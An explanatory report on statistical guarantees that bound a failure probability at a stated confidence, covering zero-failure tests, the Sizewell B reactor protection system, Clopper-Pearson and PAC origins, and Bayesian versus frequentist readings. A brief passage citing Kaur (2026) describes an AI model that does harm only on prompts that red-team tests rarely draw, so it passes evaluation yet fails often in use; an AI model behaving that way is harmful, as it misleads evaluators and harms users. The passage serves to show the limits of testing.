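# Guarantees that bound a failure probability with stated statistical confidence

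## What a claim with two probabilities says

A two-level guarantee gives a limit on how often a system fails and a limit on how often the testing method gets that first limit wrong. A typical example is "with 99% confidence, the system fails on at most 1 run in 1,000." The 99% describes the reliability of the testing method, which can be wrong because tests are only a sample and a lucky sample can make a bad system look good. Engineers and scientists make such claims when they can't test every case, either because the system behaves randomly or because it accepts too many inputs. Computer scientists often call them PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees.

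Testers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England worked with these two numbers. The station's computerised protection system has to shut the reactor down in emergencies such as a coolant leak or a pump failure. According to *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020), the final version of the system went through 5,000 simulated emergencies. These tests supported a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per emergency at 99% confidence, the level that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation recommends. If the testers had stopped after 1,000 emergencies without a failure, they could have claimed only about 1 in 218 at the same confidence.

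### The next run and the test campaign

The true failure probability, p, is the unknown chance that the system fails on one run drawn from a stated distribution. The failure bound, ε (epsilon), is the value that p is claimed not to exceed. The error of the procedure, δ (delta), is the largest chance, over the random draw of test data, that the procedure issues a false bound, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. In the opening example, ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.01. The bound ε concerns the random draw of a run, while δ concerns the random draw of test data, and most misreadings come from confusing the two.

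One of the two probabilities, the failure probability p, concerns the next run. Somebody uses the system once, under whatever conditions arise, and it either fails or does not. Some systems are random internally, as a language model is when it samples its words. Ordinary software is not, so the same inputs always produce the same failure. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that a failure probability still makes sense for such software, because inputs arrive at random during operation and some of them trigger a defect. So p depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the extreme case of a model that does harm only on a group of prompts that the test almost never draws and users almost always write. The failure probability in use can then be close to 1 however many tests the model passes.

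The claim also needs a definition of "run". At Sizewell a run was one emergency. In red teaming, where people or programs try to provoke harmful output from an AI model, Kaur counts a whole adaptive attack as one run. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has therefore completed one run. And ε applies only to a single run. A system with p = 0.001 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent runs, since 1 − 0.999^1000 is about 0.63. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which calculates how many clean runs an automated action needs before it may proceed without human approval, warns operators about this. An operator with a failure budget for a whole quarter has to calculate the number of tests from that budget.

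The other experiment, the test campaign, happens earlier. Testers draw n runs, and k of them fail. If they repeated the campaign, they would probably get a different k even though p is unchanged. Kaur calculates that a model that produces harm on 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without a harmful answer; 520 is the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. δ limits the probability that this kind of luck leads to a false certificate. Suppose a hundred laboratories separately test copies of a system whose p is slightly above 0.001, each using a method with δ = 0.01. On average, at most one will wrongly certify that p is at most 0.001. That laboratory's certificate is false, whatever the value of δ, because δ limits how often the method errs over many campaigns and is not the probability that a certificate already issued is false.

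In symbols, let D be the test data, U(D) the failure bound that the procedure computes from them, and X the next run. The guarantee is:

Pr over D [ Pr over X (the system fails on X) ≤ U(D) ] ≥ 1 − δ, for every possible value of p.

The inner probability is p itself, which averages over next runs and does not depend on the test data. The outer probability averages over test campaigns. The cap on errors has to hold for every possible value of p because the tester does not know p. A procedure that meets this condition is sound.

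Often the tester picks ε in advance and the procedure only returns "certified" or "not certified". The condition then simplifies to requiring that, whenever p is greater than ε, the chance of certifying is at most δ. The bound δ does not limit how often the tester withholds a certificate from a system with p at most ε, because withholding a certificate makes no false claim.

### The zero-failure test

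The simplest sound procedure certifies the system only if none of its n runs fails. Its formula takes a few lines to derive.

A system with failure probability p gets through one run with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, it gets through all n with probability (1 − p)^n. A false certificate requires that p exceed ε and that every run nevertheless succeed. Since (1 − p)^n shrinks as p grows, the bad systems most likely to slip through are those with p only just above ε, and even they pass with probability below (1 − ε)^n. The procedure is therefore sound if

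(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − ε) is negative so that the division turns the inequality round, gives

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the quotient is −4.60517 / −0.0010005, or 4,602.9, so the tester needs 4,603 clean runs. With 4,602, the chance of a false certificate could reach 1.0009%, just over the 1% limit. Kaur also gets 4,603 for AI evaluations, and 2,995 if a 5% error is tolerable. Systems much worse than the bound are far less likely to pass. For example, a system that fails on 2 runs in 1,000 passes all 4,603 runs in about one of every 10,000 attempts.

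The formula also works backwards. After n clean runs the procedure can issue the bound

ε = 1 − δ^(1/n),

which is the largest failure probability that would still produce a clean record with probability δ. Sizewell's 5,000 simulations give 0.00092, slightly better than the 0.001 that the claim required. Short records give very weak bounds. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* works out that ten clean runs at 95% confidence leave a failure rate of up to 25.9% open. Bishop and Povyakalo also give the handier approximation ln(1/δ)/n, which always lies a little above the exact bound and so errs on the safe side. At 95% confidence it comes to about 3/n, the "rule of three" familiar from medical statistics.

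The number of runs needed depends mostly on ε. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating policies learned by trial and error, needs about 45 failure-free episodes to certify a failure probability of at most 5% with 90% confidence. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a bound of one in a billion at 95% confidence, which would take roughly 3 billion failure-free runs to certify by sampling alone.

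None of this arithmetic holds unless the runs deserve the name. Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, attaches to such tests:

- The test data follow the same distribution as the demands in operation.
- The runs are statistically independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
- An adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs.
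- The campaign has more than 100 runs.
- No run fails.

The exact formula does not need the minimum of 100, but it does need the other conditions. A nuclear protection system meets them well. Operators normally reset it after each shutdown, so every run starts from the same state, and the right answer is easy to recognise because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. Many other systems meet the conditions poorly. If a deterministic program is run 100 times on each of 50 inputs without a failure, the log shows 5,000 clean runs, but the repeats add no evidence. At 99% confidence, the 50 distinct runs support a bound of 8.8%, not the 0.092% that 5,000 independent runs would support.

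If any run fails, the zero-failure test yields no certificate. In the nuclear setting, the engineers would correct the software and restart the whole campaign. Other procedures allow some failures but give a weaker bound, calculated from the binomial distribution as statisticians had already done in the 1930s.

### Where the form comes from

The kind of confidence statement that safety testers still use for proportions dates from 1934. In *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, Clopper and Pearson (1934) took a random sample of n individuals, x of whom have some characteristic, and computed limits for the share of the whole population that has it. They chose the limits so that, over repeated samples, the true share lies between them in a specified percentage of cases. If the characteristic is failure and the sample contains no failures, the one-sided upper limit at confidence 1 − δ is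 exactly 1 − δ^(1/n). *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as by far the most widely used exact interval. It also notes that some regulatory authorities insist on exact intervals, which contain the true value at least as often as stated.

In 1941 the American statistician Samuel Wilks based his tolerance limits on measured quantities instead of counts of failures. Manufacturers use such limits to decide how many items to measure so that the smallest and largest values enclose, say, 95% of all future items. *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* explains that his equation gives the sample size that achieves this with a specified probability, for any continuous population. If only the upper end matters, the calculation is the same as for the zero-failure test. If "failure" means a value in the top 5% of the population,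 the largest of n measurements falls below that region only if all n do, which has probability 0.95^n. With 59 measurements, this probability is below 5%. So with 95% confidence, at least 95% of future values lie below the largest of 59 measurements.

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) brought the two-level form to machine learning. Valiant asked when a program can work out a rule from examples. He required that, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the program find a rule that errs on at most a share 1/h of the cases that count. The user can raise h to tighten both limits together, though Valiant remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. To illustrate, he described an urn holding a vast number of marbles of only ten types, from which someone wants a sample that includes every type except, at most, some that together make up under 1% of the urn. His general bound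 on the sample size is 2h(S + ln h) for S types. With h = 100 and S = 10, a sample of 2,921 marbles is enough for more than a 99% probability of success, whatever the proportions of the types. In Valiant's setting the examples also determine the rule, so the bound has to cover every rule the program might have picked, whereas Sizewell's testers were testing one finished system.

Statistical model checking followed in the early 2000s. It simulates random runs of a system to estimate the probability that the system satisfies a formal property, which helps when the system has too many states to analyse completely. Younes and Simmons (2002), in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, called their verification "probabilistic in two senses". The property can itself be about a probability, for example that a message arrives within a time limit at least 99%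 of the time, and the verdict can be wrong, with a probability that the user caps beforehand. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, used the same idea to estimate the probability with a sample size known in advance. The two papers use the letters differently.

### Three meanings of epsilon, and other letters that move

In a two-level guarantee of the kind described so far, ε is an upper bound on the failure probability. Hérault and colleagues instead use ε for the margin of an estimate. Their procedure returns an estimated probability that, with probability at least 1 − δ, lies within ε of the true one. In sampling formulas for a margin, the number of runs grows with 1/ε². A widely used formula is n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), which requires about 2.65 million runs for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. The zero-failure test requires 4,603 runs with the same values.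 A small margin also doesn't imply a small failure probability. If the estimate is 3% and the margin is 0.1 percentage points, the system may fail on 3.1% of its runs. To avoid confusion, this report uses h for the margin (unrelated to Valiant's h).

Learning theorists also use ε for the distance from the best achievable value. When no rule under consideration is perfect, they ask only that the learned rule do nearly as well as the best one. If the best rule errs on 8% of cases and ε is 0.01, the learned rule may err on up to 9%, so reading ε as a 1% failure bound understates the bound by a factor of nine. A learned policy whose average reward is within ε of the highest possible can also fail often, if the best policy does too.

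The meaning of delta also varies. PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, offers several simulation methods, and its manual page *Statistical Model Checking* labels delta "Confidence" in one and "Indifference" in another. In the first, delta is actually the error probability, so a user who wants 99% confidence has to enter 0.01. In the second, it is the half-width of a zone around the threshold where the user would accept either verdict. Calafiore and Campi (2005) introduced the scenario approach in *Uncertain convex programs*. This approach chooses an engineering design that satisfies a random sample of constraints, and it uses β where others use δ. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), on software that suppresses false alarms in intensive care, keeps δ for the error but uses α for the share of suppressed alarms that may turn out to be real. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy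 and Perl, 2026) uses δ for the acceptable failure probability itself.

| Field and source | Failure bound (ε) | Error of the procedure (δ) | Letters with another role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reliability testing, Bishop and Povyakalo | q | α | |
| PAC learning, Valiant | 1/h | 1/h | h is not a margin |
| Model checking by hypothesis test, Younes and Simmons | 1 − θ + δ, where θ is the required success probability | β | δ is the half-width of the indifference zone; α caps the rejection of true properties |
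| Model checking by estimation, Hérault and colleagues | none; the output is an estimate | δ | ε is the margin |
| Scenario approach, Calafiore and Campi | ε | β | δ is the uncertain quantity in the constraints |
| Alarm suppression, *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* | α | δ | |
| Program analysis, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* | τ | δ | |
| Evaluation of learned policies, *CORE-RL* | p* | δ | |
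| AI certification, Levy and Perl | δ | α | ε is the range of input disturbances |

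## Reading the confidence level and reducing the pair to one number

Suppose a system has run 4,603 times without a failure, and its maker holds a certificate for a failure probability of at most 0.001 at 99% confidence. A buyer cannot tell from the 99% alone how likely this particular system is to meet the bound. Statisticians interpret the 99% in two ways, and each has a drawback.

### The error rate of a method, or a degree of belief

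Frequentist statisticians treat the 99% as a property of the method. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1934, told researchers to collect data, compute the limits and state that the true value lies between them. A researcher who does this at the 99% level throughout a career will be wrong in at most 1% of cases. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes Neyman's reply to the question of whether the same probability applies to limits computed from a sample already drawn: "The answer is obviously in the negative." The true failure probability p is a fixed number, so a bound printed on a certificate is either true or false.

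The campaigns can test different systems. The limit on errors holds for every value of p, as *Probability and Statistical Inference* also requires of confidence intervals, so it holds over a mixture of experiments. A laboratory that tests a reactor protection system one year and a railway signal the next, always with δ = 0.01, will issue a false bound in at most 1% of its campaigns in the long run, without having to assume anything about how reliable the systems are.

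Bayesian statisticians describe their own uncertainty about p with a probability distribution. They choose a prior before the test, update it on the results, and read from the posterior how probable it is that p is at most 0.001. They can then properly say "there is a 99% probability that this system meets the bound", which answers the buyer's question. The answer depends on the prior, though, so two people with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same test. Morey and colleagues recount that when Neyman presented his theory of confidence intervals, the statistician Arthur Bowley suspected a "confidence trick". Bowley argued that people need the chance that the true value lies within the limits, and that to get it they must first judge how likely the possible values were beforehand.

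*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 surveys with more than 15,000 participants and finds that students, researchers and teachers of statistics often misread a confidence interval as a range that holds the true value with the stated probability. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* calls the meaning of an interval "impossible to describe" once actual numbers have replaced the formula.

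A procedure can be sound at a stated confidence level without justifying that much confidence in each result. Morey and colleagues describe a 50% procedure that returns either every number or no number, depending on which of two measurements is larger. A similar procedure for failure bounds would ignore the test data and declare "p is at most 1" in 99 campaigns out of 100, picked at random, and "p is 0" in the remaining one. It is sound at 99% confidence because the first statement is always true. Yet nobody who received the second statement should be 99% sure that the system never fails. The zero-failure test is far more sensible because its verdict depends on the data, but its soundness is also a property of the method, not of any one certificate.

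In *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, Lee (2026) argues that frequentists can say more about a particular interval than that it either contains the true value or doesn't, and draws a comparison with medical diagnosis. Suppose 10% of patients have flu, and a rapid test detects 75% of infections and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has flu with probability 81%, and a doctor can act on that number although the patient either has flu or does not. In a companion paper, *Confidence as Forecast*, Lee (2026) treats the confidence level as a forecast. Someone who must state one probability that an interval contains the true value, and who is penalized for bad forecasts, minimizes the average penalty by stating the confidence level. This remains the best forecast after the data arrive, provided they give no further clue about whether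 the interval is right.

That proviso fails for a certificate. Before the campaign, there is at most a 1% chance that it will end in a false certificate. Once the system has passed, the certificate is either true or false, depending on whether p is at most 0.001. The probability that it is true depends on how common good systems are, just as the 81% depends on how common flu is. If only 1% of patients had flu, the same test result would mean a 27% chance of infection.

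### How many certified systems are bad

The same dependence can make most certificates false even though the test is sound. Suppose makers submit a million systems to the 4,603-run test. Of these, 999,000 have p = 0.0011, just above the bound, and the other 1,000 never fail. A system with p = 0.0011 passes with probability 0.9989^4603, or about 0.63%, which is within the 1% limit. About 6,300 bad systems therefore pass, along with all 1,000 good ones, so 86% of the roughly 7,300 certified systems exceed the bound.

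δ limits the chance that a bad system passes. The buyer is asking for the chance that a system which passed is bad, and that also depends on what makers submit. If only a tenth of the submitted systems had p = 0.0011 and the rest never failed, the share of false certificates would be 0.07%.

The 86% sounds worse than it is, because each of those bad systems fails on 1.1 runs in 1,000 where the certificate allows 1, and few buyers would notice the difference. Systems that exceed the bound by more seldom pass. If the 999,000 bad systems had p = 0.002, about one in 10,000 of them would pass, and only about 9% of certificates would be false. With p = 0.01, practically none would pass. In a plausible population, the false certificates belong mostly to systems that just miss the bound. The buyer still shouldn't read 99% as the share of certified systems that meet the bound.

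A laboratory's own records give some information about that share. On average, it issues false certificates to at most 1% of the systems submitted, so if far more than 1% pass, most of the passes must be genuine. In the example, only 0.73% of submissions passed. The test could have let through more than that by luck alone, so a laboratory that saw this figure would have reason to worry.

### "If no counterexample is found"

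A single sentence can easily confuse the buyer's question with the test's guarantee. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) train control policies for simulated robots and test each candidate on randomly drawn scenarios. A scenario in which the policy breaks a requirement is a counterexample. Their guarantee rests on a theorem that if the check returns no counterexample, then with probability at least 1 − δ the failure probability is at most ε.

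Taken literally, this is a claim about policies that have passed, like the doctor's 81%. No test based on random scenarios can support it without a prior. If every policy that reaches the check is bad, every pass is false, and the probability in the theorem is 0. For a policy fixed beforehand, the check can guarantee that if the failure probability exceeds ε, it finds a counterexample with probability at least 1 − δ. Equivalently, with probability at least 1 − δ, either the check finds a counterexample or the failure probability is at most ε. The literal claim instead gives a probability conditional on the policy having passed.

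Curcio and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they define a good solution as a policy that "with probability at least 1 − δ" has a failure probability of at most ε. A particular policy's failure probability is fixed, so the probability 1 − δ describes the procedure used to check the policy.

Their algorithm also repeats the check. When a candidate fails, the search adds the counterexamples to its training scenarios and proposes another policy, until one passes or the computing budget runs out. If the search tests ten bad candidates and each has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 9.6%. The certificates in the experiments are still stronger than the theorem's wording implies, because the test used more scenarios than it needed. With ε and δ both at 1%, a zero-failure test needs 459 clean scenarios, and Curcio and colleagues report that a policy had to survive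 well over 1,000. A policy that fails on more than 1% of scenarios survives 1,000 with a probability below 1 in 23,000, so even a hundred bad candidates would produce a false pass in fewer than one search in 200.

In the same paper, Curcio and colleagues ran the check on 25 publicly available pre-trained policies, and six passed. With δ = 1%, the expected number of false passes among the 25 is at most 0.25, so most of the six probably do meet the bound. This conclusion depends on the high pass rate as well as on the 1%.

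### Where the two readings nearly meet

For a clean record, the two schools can arrive at almost the same number of runs. Take a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. After n clean runs, each value keeps a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, the probability that a system with that p would have produced the record. The belief left above ε is the area under this curve from ε to 1, divided by the whole area:

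(1 − ε)^(n+1).

With a uniform prior, the Bayesian formula has (1 − ε)^(n+1) where the frequentist formula has (1 − ε)^n, so the prior counts as exactly one extra clean run. A Bayesian needs 4,602 clean runs for 99% belief that p ≤ 0.001, while a frequentist needs 4,603 for 99% confidence. Both figures appear in the literature. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, give 4,602 and explain that only a 0.01 probability remains that p exceeds 0.001, which is the Bayesian reading.

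The agreement depends on the uniform prior. Before the test, that prior gives a 0.1% chance that p is at most 0.001, and 0.1% of the million submitted systems in the example also met the bound. Yet after a pass, the probability that p exceeds the bound is 1% under the uniform prior and 86% in the example. Under the uniform prior, almost all the probability above the bound is on systems that fail often, such as once in two runs or once in fifty, and a few hundred clean runs rule those out. In the example, every system over the bound had a failure probability of 0.0011, and 4,603 runs are too few to reliably distinguish such a system from a good one. Anyone who reports a posterior probability should therefore say how much prior probability lay just above the bound.

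### From two numbers to one

A larger safety analysis often has room for only one number. Engineers analysing a whole power plant, for example, want to enter a single probability that the protection system fails in the next emergency. Producing that number requires merging two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is about how the system will behave, like the uncertainty about which face of a fair die will come up. Epistemic uncertainty is about the value of p, which the assessor doesn't know because they have seen only some of the evidence. More testing reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

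People often merge the failure bound and the confidence level by dropping one of them. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* reports that, under the guidance in the safety standard IEC 61508, nearly 500,000 hours of operation without a failure may give 99% confidence "that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure". About 460,000 failure-free hours do support 99% confidence, but only that the software fails at most once per 100,000 hours on average. Software that fails exactly once per 100,000 hours on average has only a 37% chance of running for its next 100,000 hours without a failure. The quoted sentence treats the confidence in a bound on the failure rate as the probability that the software will run without failing.

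An assessor who holds a Bayesian belief about p can correctly merge the bound and its confidence level by averaging p over that belief, which gives the chance of failure on the next run. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show how far this average can be from the value the assessor thinks most likely. They model an expert who considers 0.003 the most likely failure probability but allows for much higher values. IEC 61508 groups systems into safety integrity levels, and level 2 covers failure probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01. Once the expert's confidence that the system is in level 2 or better drops below about 67%, the average rises above 0.01 and the system belongs in level 1. They also asked 12 specialists to judge a nuclear safety function. Three doubted it strongly. The other nine were about 90% confident that it reached level 2, yet their average was 0.01, on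 the boundary between levels 1 and 2.

To compute the average, the assessor needs a complete distribution, and few experts can supply one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the difficulty: the prior has to capture all of a person's beliefs and nothing else, over a continuous range of values. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask for a single statement. The expert believes, with probability 1 − x, that p is at most y. So x is the doubt and y the claim. They then look for the worst distribution that fits this statement, in two steps:

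1. Belief of 1 − x lies somewhere between 0 and y. The average is highest if all of it sits at y, which contributes (1 − x)y.
2. The remaining belief x lies somewhere between y and 1. The average is highest if all of it sits at 1, meaning a system that always fails, which contributes x.

Whatever the expert's full beliefs are, the chance of failure on the next run is therefore at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

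If an expert is 99% sure that p is at most 0.001, then x = 0.01, y = 0.001, and the bound is 0.01099. The chance of failure on the next run could be as high as about 1 in 91, eleven times the claimed limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Claiming a smaller limit on p at the same confidence barely lowers the bound, as the second row of the table shows.

| Belief about p | Chance of failure on the next run, at most |
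|---|---|
| 99% sure that p ≤ 0.001 | 0.01099 |
| 99% sure that p ≤ 0.0001 | 0.01010 |
| 99.9% sure that p ≤ 0.001 | 0.00200 |
| 99.91% sure that p ≤ 0.0001 | 0.00100 |
| 99.9% sure that the system never fails | 0.00100 |

The fourth row corresponds to an argument that Bishop and colleagues heard during the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor. The original requirement for the protection system was a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and the experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. Some reasoned, roughly, that because they were fairly sure of 1 in 10,000, they could treat the weaker claim of 1 in 1,000 as certain. Under the formula, an expert needs 99.91% confidence in 0.0001 to use 0.001 as a plain probability. At 99% confidence the safe figure is 0.0101, ten times too high. Bloomfield and colleagues call the reasoning unforgiving, because the doubt x must always be smaller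 than the final figure. For a target of 0.00001 the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, and they doubt that anybody would believe an expert who claimed it.

The formula is harsh because it places all the doubt on a system that always fails. If the expert could show that p is at most 100 times the claimed bound, the doubt for the 99% claim would be placed at p = 0.1 and the result would be 0.002. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this option but consider it harder to defend. An expert who can state a full prior can get a much lower figure. With the uniform prior and 4,602 clean runs, belief in p ≤ 0.001 is 99%, and the average of p is 1 in 4,604, or 0.00022. The formula gives a figure fifty times higher from the same 99% because it uses only one point of the posterior.

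The confidence level of a frequentist certificate does not determine x. A buyer who substitutes δ for x implicitly assumes a prior under which the two are equal. In the million-system example, a buyer who knew the population would have a doubt of 0.86 after a pass, and the formula would return 0.86. The correct average is 0.00095, since 86% of certified systems fail on 0.11% of runs. The formula can therefore be very loose here too, but entering 0.01 for x would be wrong.

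### Clean runs after the belief

The bound falls quickly when the system works without failure after the expert has stated the belief. A system that always fails cannot survive even one run, so the worst case changes. Bishop and colleagues prove that it still consists of two points. Belief 1 − x sits at y, and the doubt x sits at some value z that is low enough to survive the test fairly often and high enough to hurt. Each part of the belief loses weight according to its chance of surviving the test. After n clean runs the favourable part weighs A = (1 − x)(1 − y)^n and the doubt weighs B = x(1 − z)^n. The chance of failure on the next run is then at most the largest value, over all z, of the weighted average

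(A·y + B·z) / (A + B).

For an expert who is 99% sure that p is at most 0.0005, the worst z is 1 with no runs, about 0.5 after a single clean run and about 0.02 after 50. Bishop and colleagues calculated the bound for three levels of initial belief in that claim:

| Clean runs after the belief | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0505 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0268 | 0.0133 | 0.0030 |
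| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

Fifty failure-free runs lower the 99% expert's bound from 21 times the claimed value to about 1.15 times. These have to be new runs. If the expert became 99% sure because of a test campaign, the 99% already reflects that campaign's runs, and counting them again would overstate the evidence.

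The bound never falls below y, however many runs succeed, because the worst case keeps all the favourable belief exactly at y. Bishop and colleagues consider this too strict for most real experts, who would trust a system more as it kept working. They therefore let the expert state a probability that the system has no faults. If the 99% includes a 50% belief in a fault-free system, 1,000 clean runs lower the bound to 0.00019, and if it includes 90%, they lower it to 0.00003. The evidence for a fault-free system might be a very simple design and a formal proof of correctness, which is different in kind from evidence for a tiny failure probability. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to be more comfortable with such an argument than with claiming that a complex, faulty system almost never fails.

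### Many future runs

Bishop and colleagues warn against using a bound of 0.0105 on the chance of failure on the next run to calculate the chance of surviving many runs. The 0.0105 is mostly doubt about which system the engineer has, and the system stays the same from run to run. In the worst case for an expert who is 99% sure that p is at most 0.0005, the system has p = 0.0005 with probability 0.99 and otherwise fails on every run. The chance of surviving 1,000 runs is then 0.99 × 0.9995^1000, or about 60%. Treating 0.0105 as an independent chance of failure on each run would instead give (1 − 0.0105)^1000, or about 1 in 38,000.

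For survival, the error is at least on the safe side, since raising the average to a power never overstates the true chance of surviving. For repeated failure, it understates the risk. Suppose a second attempt follows whenever the first one fails. Squaring 0.0105 gives a bound of about 1 in 9,000 on the chance that both attempts fail. But in the worst case, the expert's 1% doubt concerns a system that always fails, so the chance that both fail is about 1%, or ninety times that bound.

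The proper method, called conservative Bayesian inference, searches for the worst prior separately for each question. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies the method to the posterior confidence that p lies below a bound. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve it for the chance of surviving a given number of future runs, whether or not the record contains failures. For the 99% expert above, after 1,000 clean runs, their solution gives a 60.5% chance of surviving 1,000 more. Raising Bishop and colleagues' bound to the power of 1,000 gives 60.4% at that point, so the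 shortcut is only slightly more pessimistic after long testing but much more pessimistic before it.

Salako and Muhammad also show how much a complete prior contributes. With the uniform prior, 4,602 clean runs give a 99.01% chance that the next 46 runs all succeed. They then keep only how much belief that prior puts on a failure probability p below one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior that agrees with these three amounts, the same claim takes 46,861 clean runs. That prior puts 99.99% of the belief near p = 0.00024. A system with this p passes a test of 4,602 runs about one time in three and still has slightly more than a 1% chance of failing within the next 46 runs. In this example, an assessor who cannot justify the smooth shape of the uniform prior needs about ten times as many clean runs.

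With one failure in the record, the required total rises to 9,229 runs under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the conservative one. If the assessor has stated only one belief, as in the x + y − xy bound, a single failure makes the worst-case chance of surviving zero, regardless of how many runs succeeded. This is because the worst prior can put the favourable belief on a system that never fails. The failure rules that system out, leaving one that nearly always fails. Salako and Muhammad see this as evidence that the stated beliefs were insufficient to support the claim, rather than as a defect of the method.

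### A bound that needs no prior

One single number is available to people who refuse to state any prior. It is the chance that a system passes the whole campaign and then fails on the very next run. For a system with failure probability p, this is

p(1 − p)^n.

A system is unlikely to pass the test and then fail on the next run, because it rarely fails if p is small and rarely passes if p is large. The chance of doing both is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 0.37/(n + 1) unless the test is very short. With n = 4,603, it is at most 0.00008, or 1 in 12,500. This bound holds for every system, and so for any mixture of systems that makers might submit. With the same n, the chance of passing and then failing at least once in the next 1,000 runs is at most 7.2%.

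These figures suit someone who is setting a rule, such as a regulator who lets systems into service only if they pass 4,603 clean runs. Out of a million submitted systems, on average at most 80 will pass and then fail on first use. The figures are less useful to someone buying a certified system, because they count systems that never passed as harmless. To get the failure rate among certified systems, the buyer has to divide the share that pass and then fail by the share that pass. In the example of the million systems, about 7,300 pass and about 7 of those fail on first use. That is a rate of 0.00095, the average found earlier, and calculating it requires knowing or assuming how many systems pass.

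## Choosing the failure bound, the confidence and the number of tests

Before requiring 4,603 runs without a failure, a regulator has to define a run and a failure. It also has to decide how high a failure probability to accept, and how large a chance that a worse system passes by luck. It should then check that an acceptable system is likely to pass. Many plans omit this step, although it can change the number of runs by a factor of four.

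### Failures, runs and hours

The definition of failure should be precise enough that two people reading the same log count the same failures. Where people could disagree about whether a deviation was dangerous, testers can count every deviation as a failure. Every dangerous failure is also a deviation, so a bound on the probability of any deviation also holds for dangerous failures. However, a harmless deviation can then make the system fail the test.

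The unit of exposure depends on how people use the system. Under IEC 61508, engineers measure a system that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, by its failures per demand, and a system that acts constantly by its dangerous failures per hour. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it survives T hours with probability e^(−λT), so the zero-failure test takes

T = ln(1/δ)/λ hours.

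A long test record can be worthless if the tester chooses a poor unit to count as a run. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that adds 1 to a counter at every call and gives a wrong answer when the counter overflows at call 65,536. After 65,535 clean calls, a tester who counted each call as a run would claim, with 99% confidence, a failure probability of at most about 1 in 14,000, although the next call would certainly fail. The calls are not independent, because the counter carries over from one to the next. If operators restart the program every night, a day of operation is a sensible run. If they leave it on for months, the tester must too, and 65,535 calls may be less than one run.

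Their second example is a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have worked for 35,040 hours before failing on the leap day of 2020. Daniels and Tudor use it to show that a long clean record can create false confidence that software is correct. The two-level claim is weaker, and the program satisfies it. At 95% confidence, 35,040 clean hours support a bound of one failure per 11,700 hours, and the program fails only once every four years. The claim becomes false if the tester runs 100 copies side by side and counts 3.5 million hours. The bound would then be one failure per 1.17 million hours, and each copy fails about 33 times as often. The copies share one calendar, so the extra 99 add hours but no evidence about leap days.

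### Which number is free

The tester can choose only two of ε, δ and n, and those two determine the third. A regulator or customer often sets ε and δ, and the tester calculates n. In other projects, n is fixed first because each run is expensive or the log already exists, so the tester chooses δ and calculates ε. With the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the lowest failure bound a tester can claim at 95% confidence is 0.57%, even if the model refuses every request. That bound also requires the requests to be independent draws from what users will ask.

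If all three numbers are set independently, the test may be impossible to pass. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a handbook for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the example of 100 runs meant to show a failure probability below 3% with 99% confidence. A system that fails 3% of the time has a 4.8% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, which is more than the 1% allowed. Even 100 runs without a failure are therefore not enough, and the tester needs at least 152.

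The bound ε should come from the harm that people are willing to accept. Suppose a plant's operators expect one emergency every ten years and will accept one unanswered emergency in 10,000 years. The protection system may then fail on at most 1 emergency in 1,000, so ε is 0.001. If a second, independent safeguard catches some of the failures, ε can be larger.

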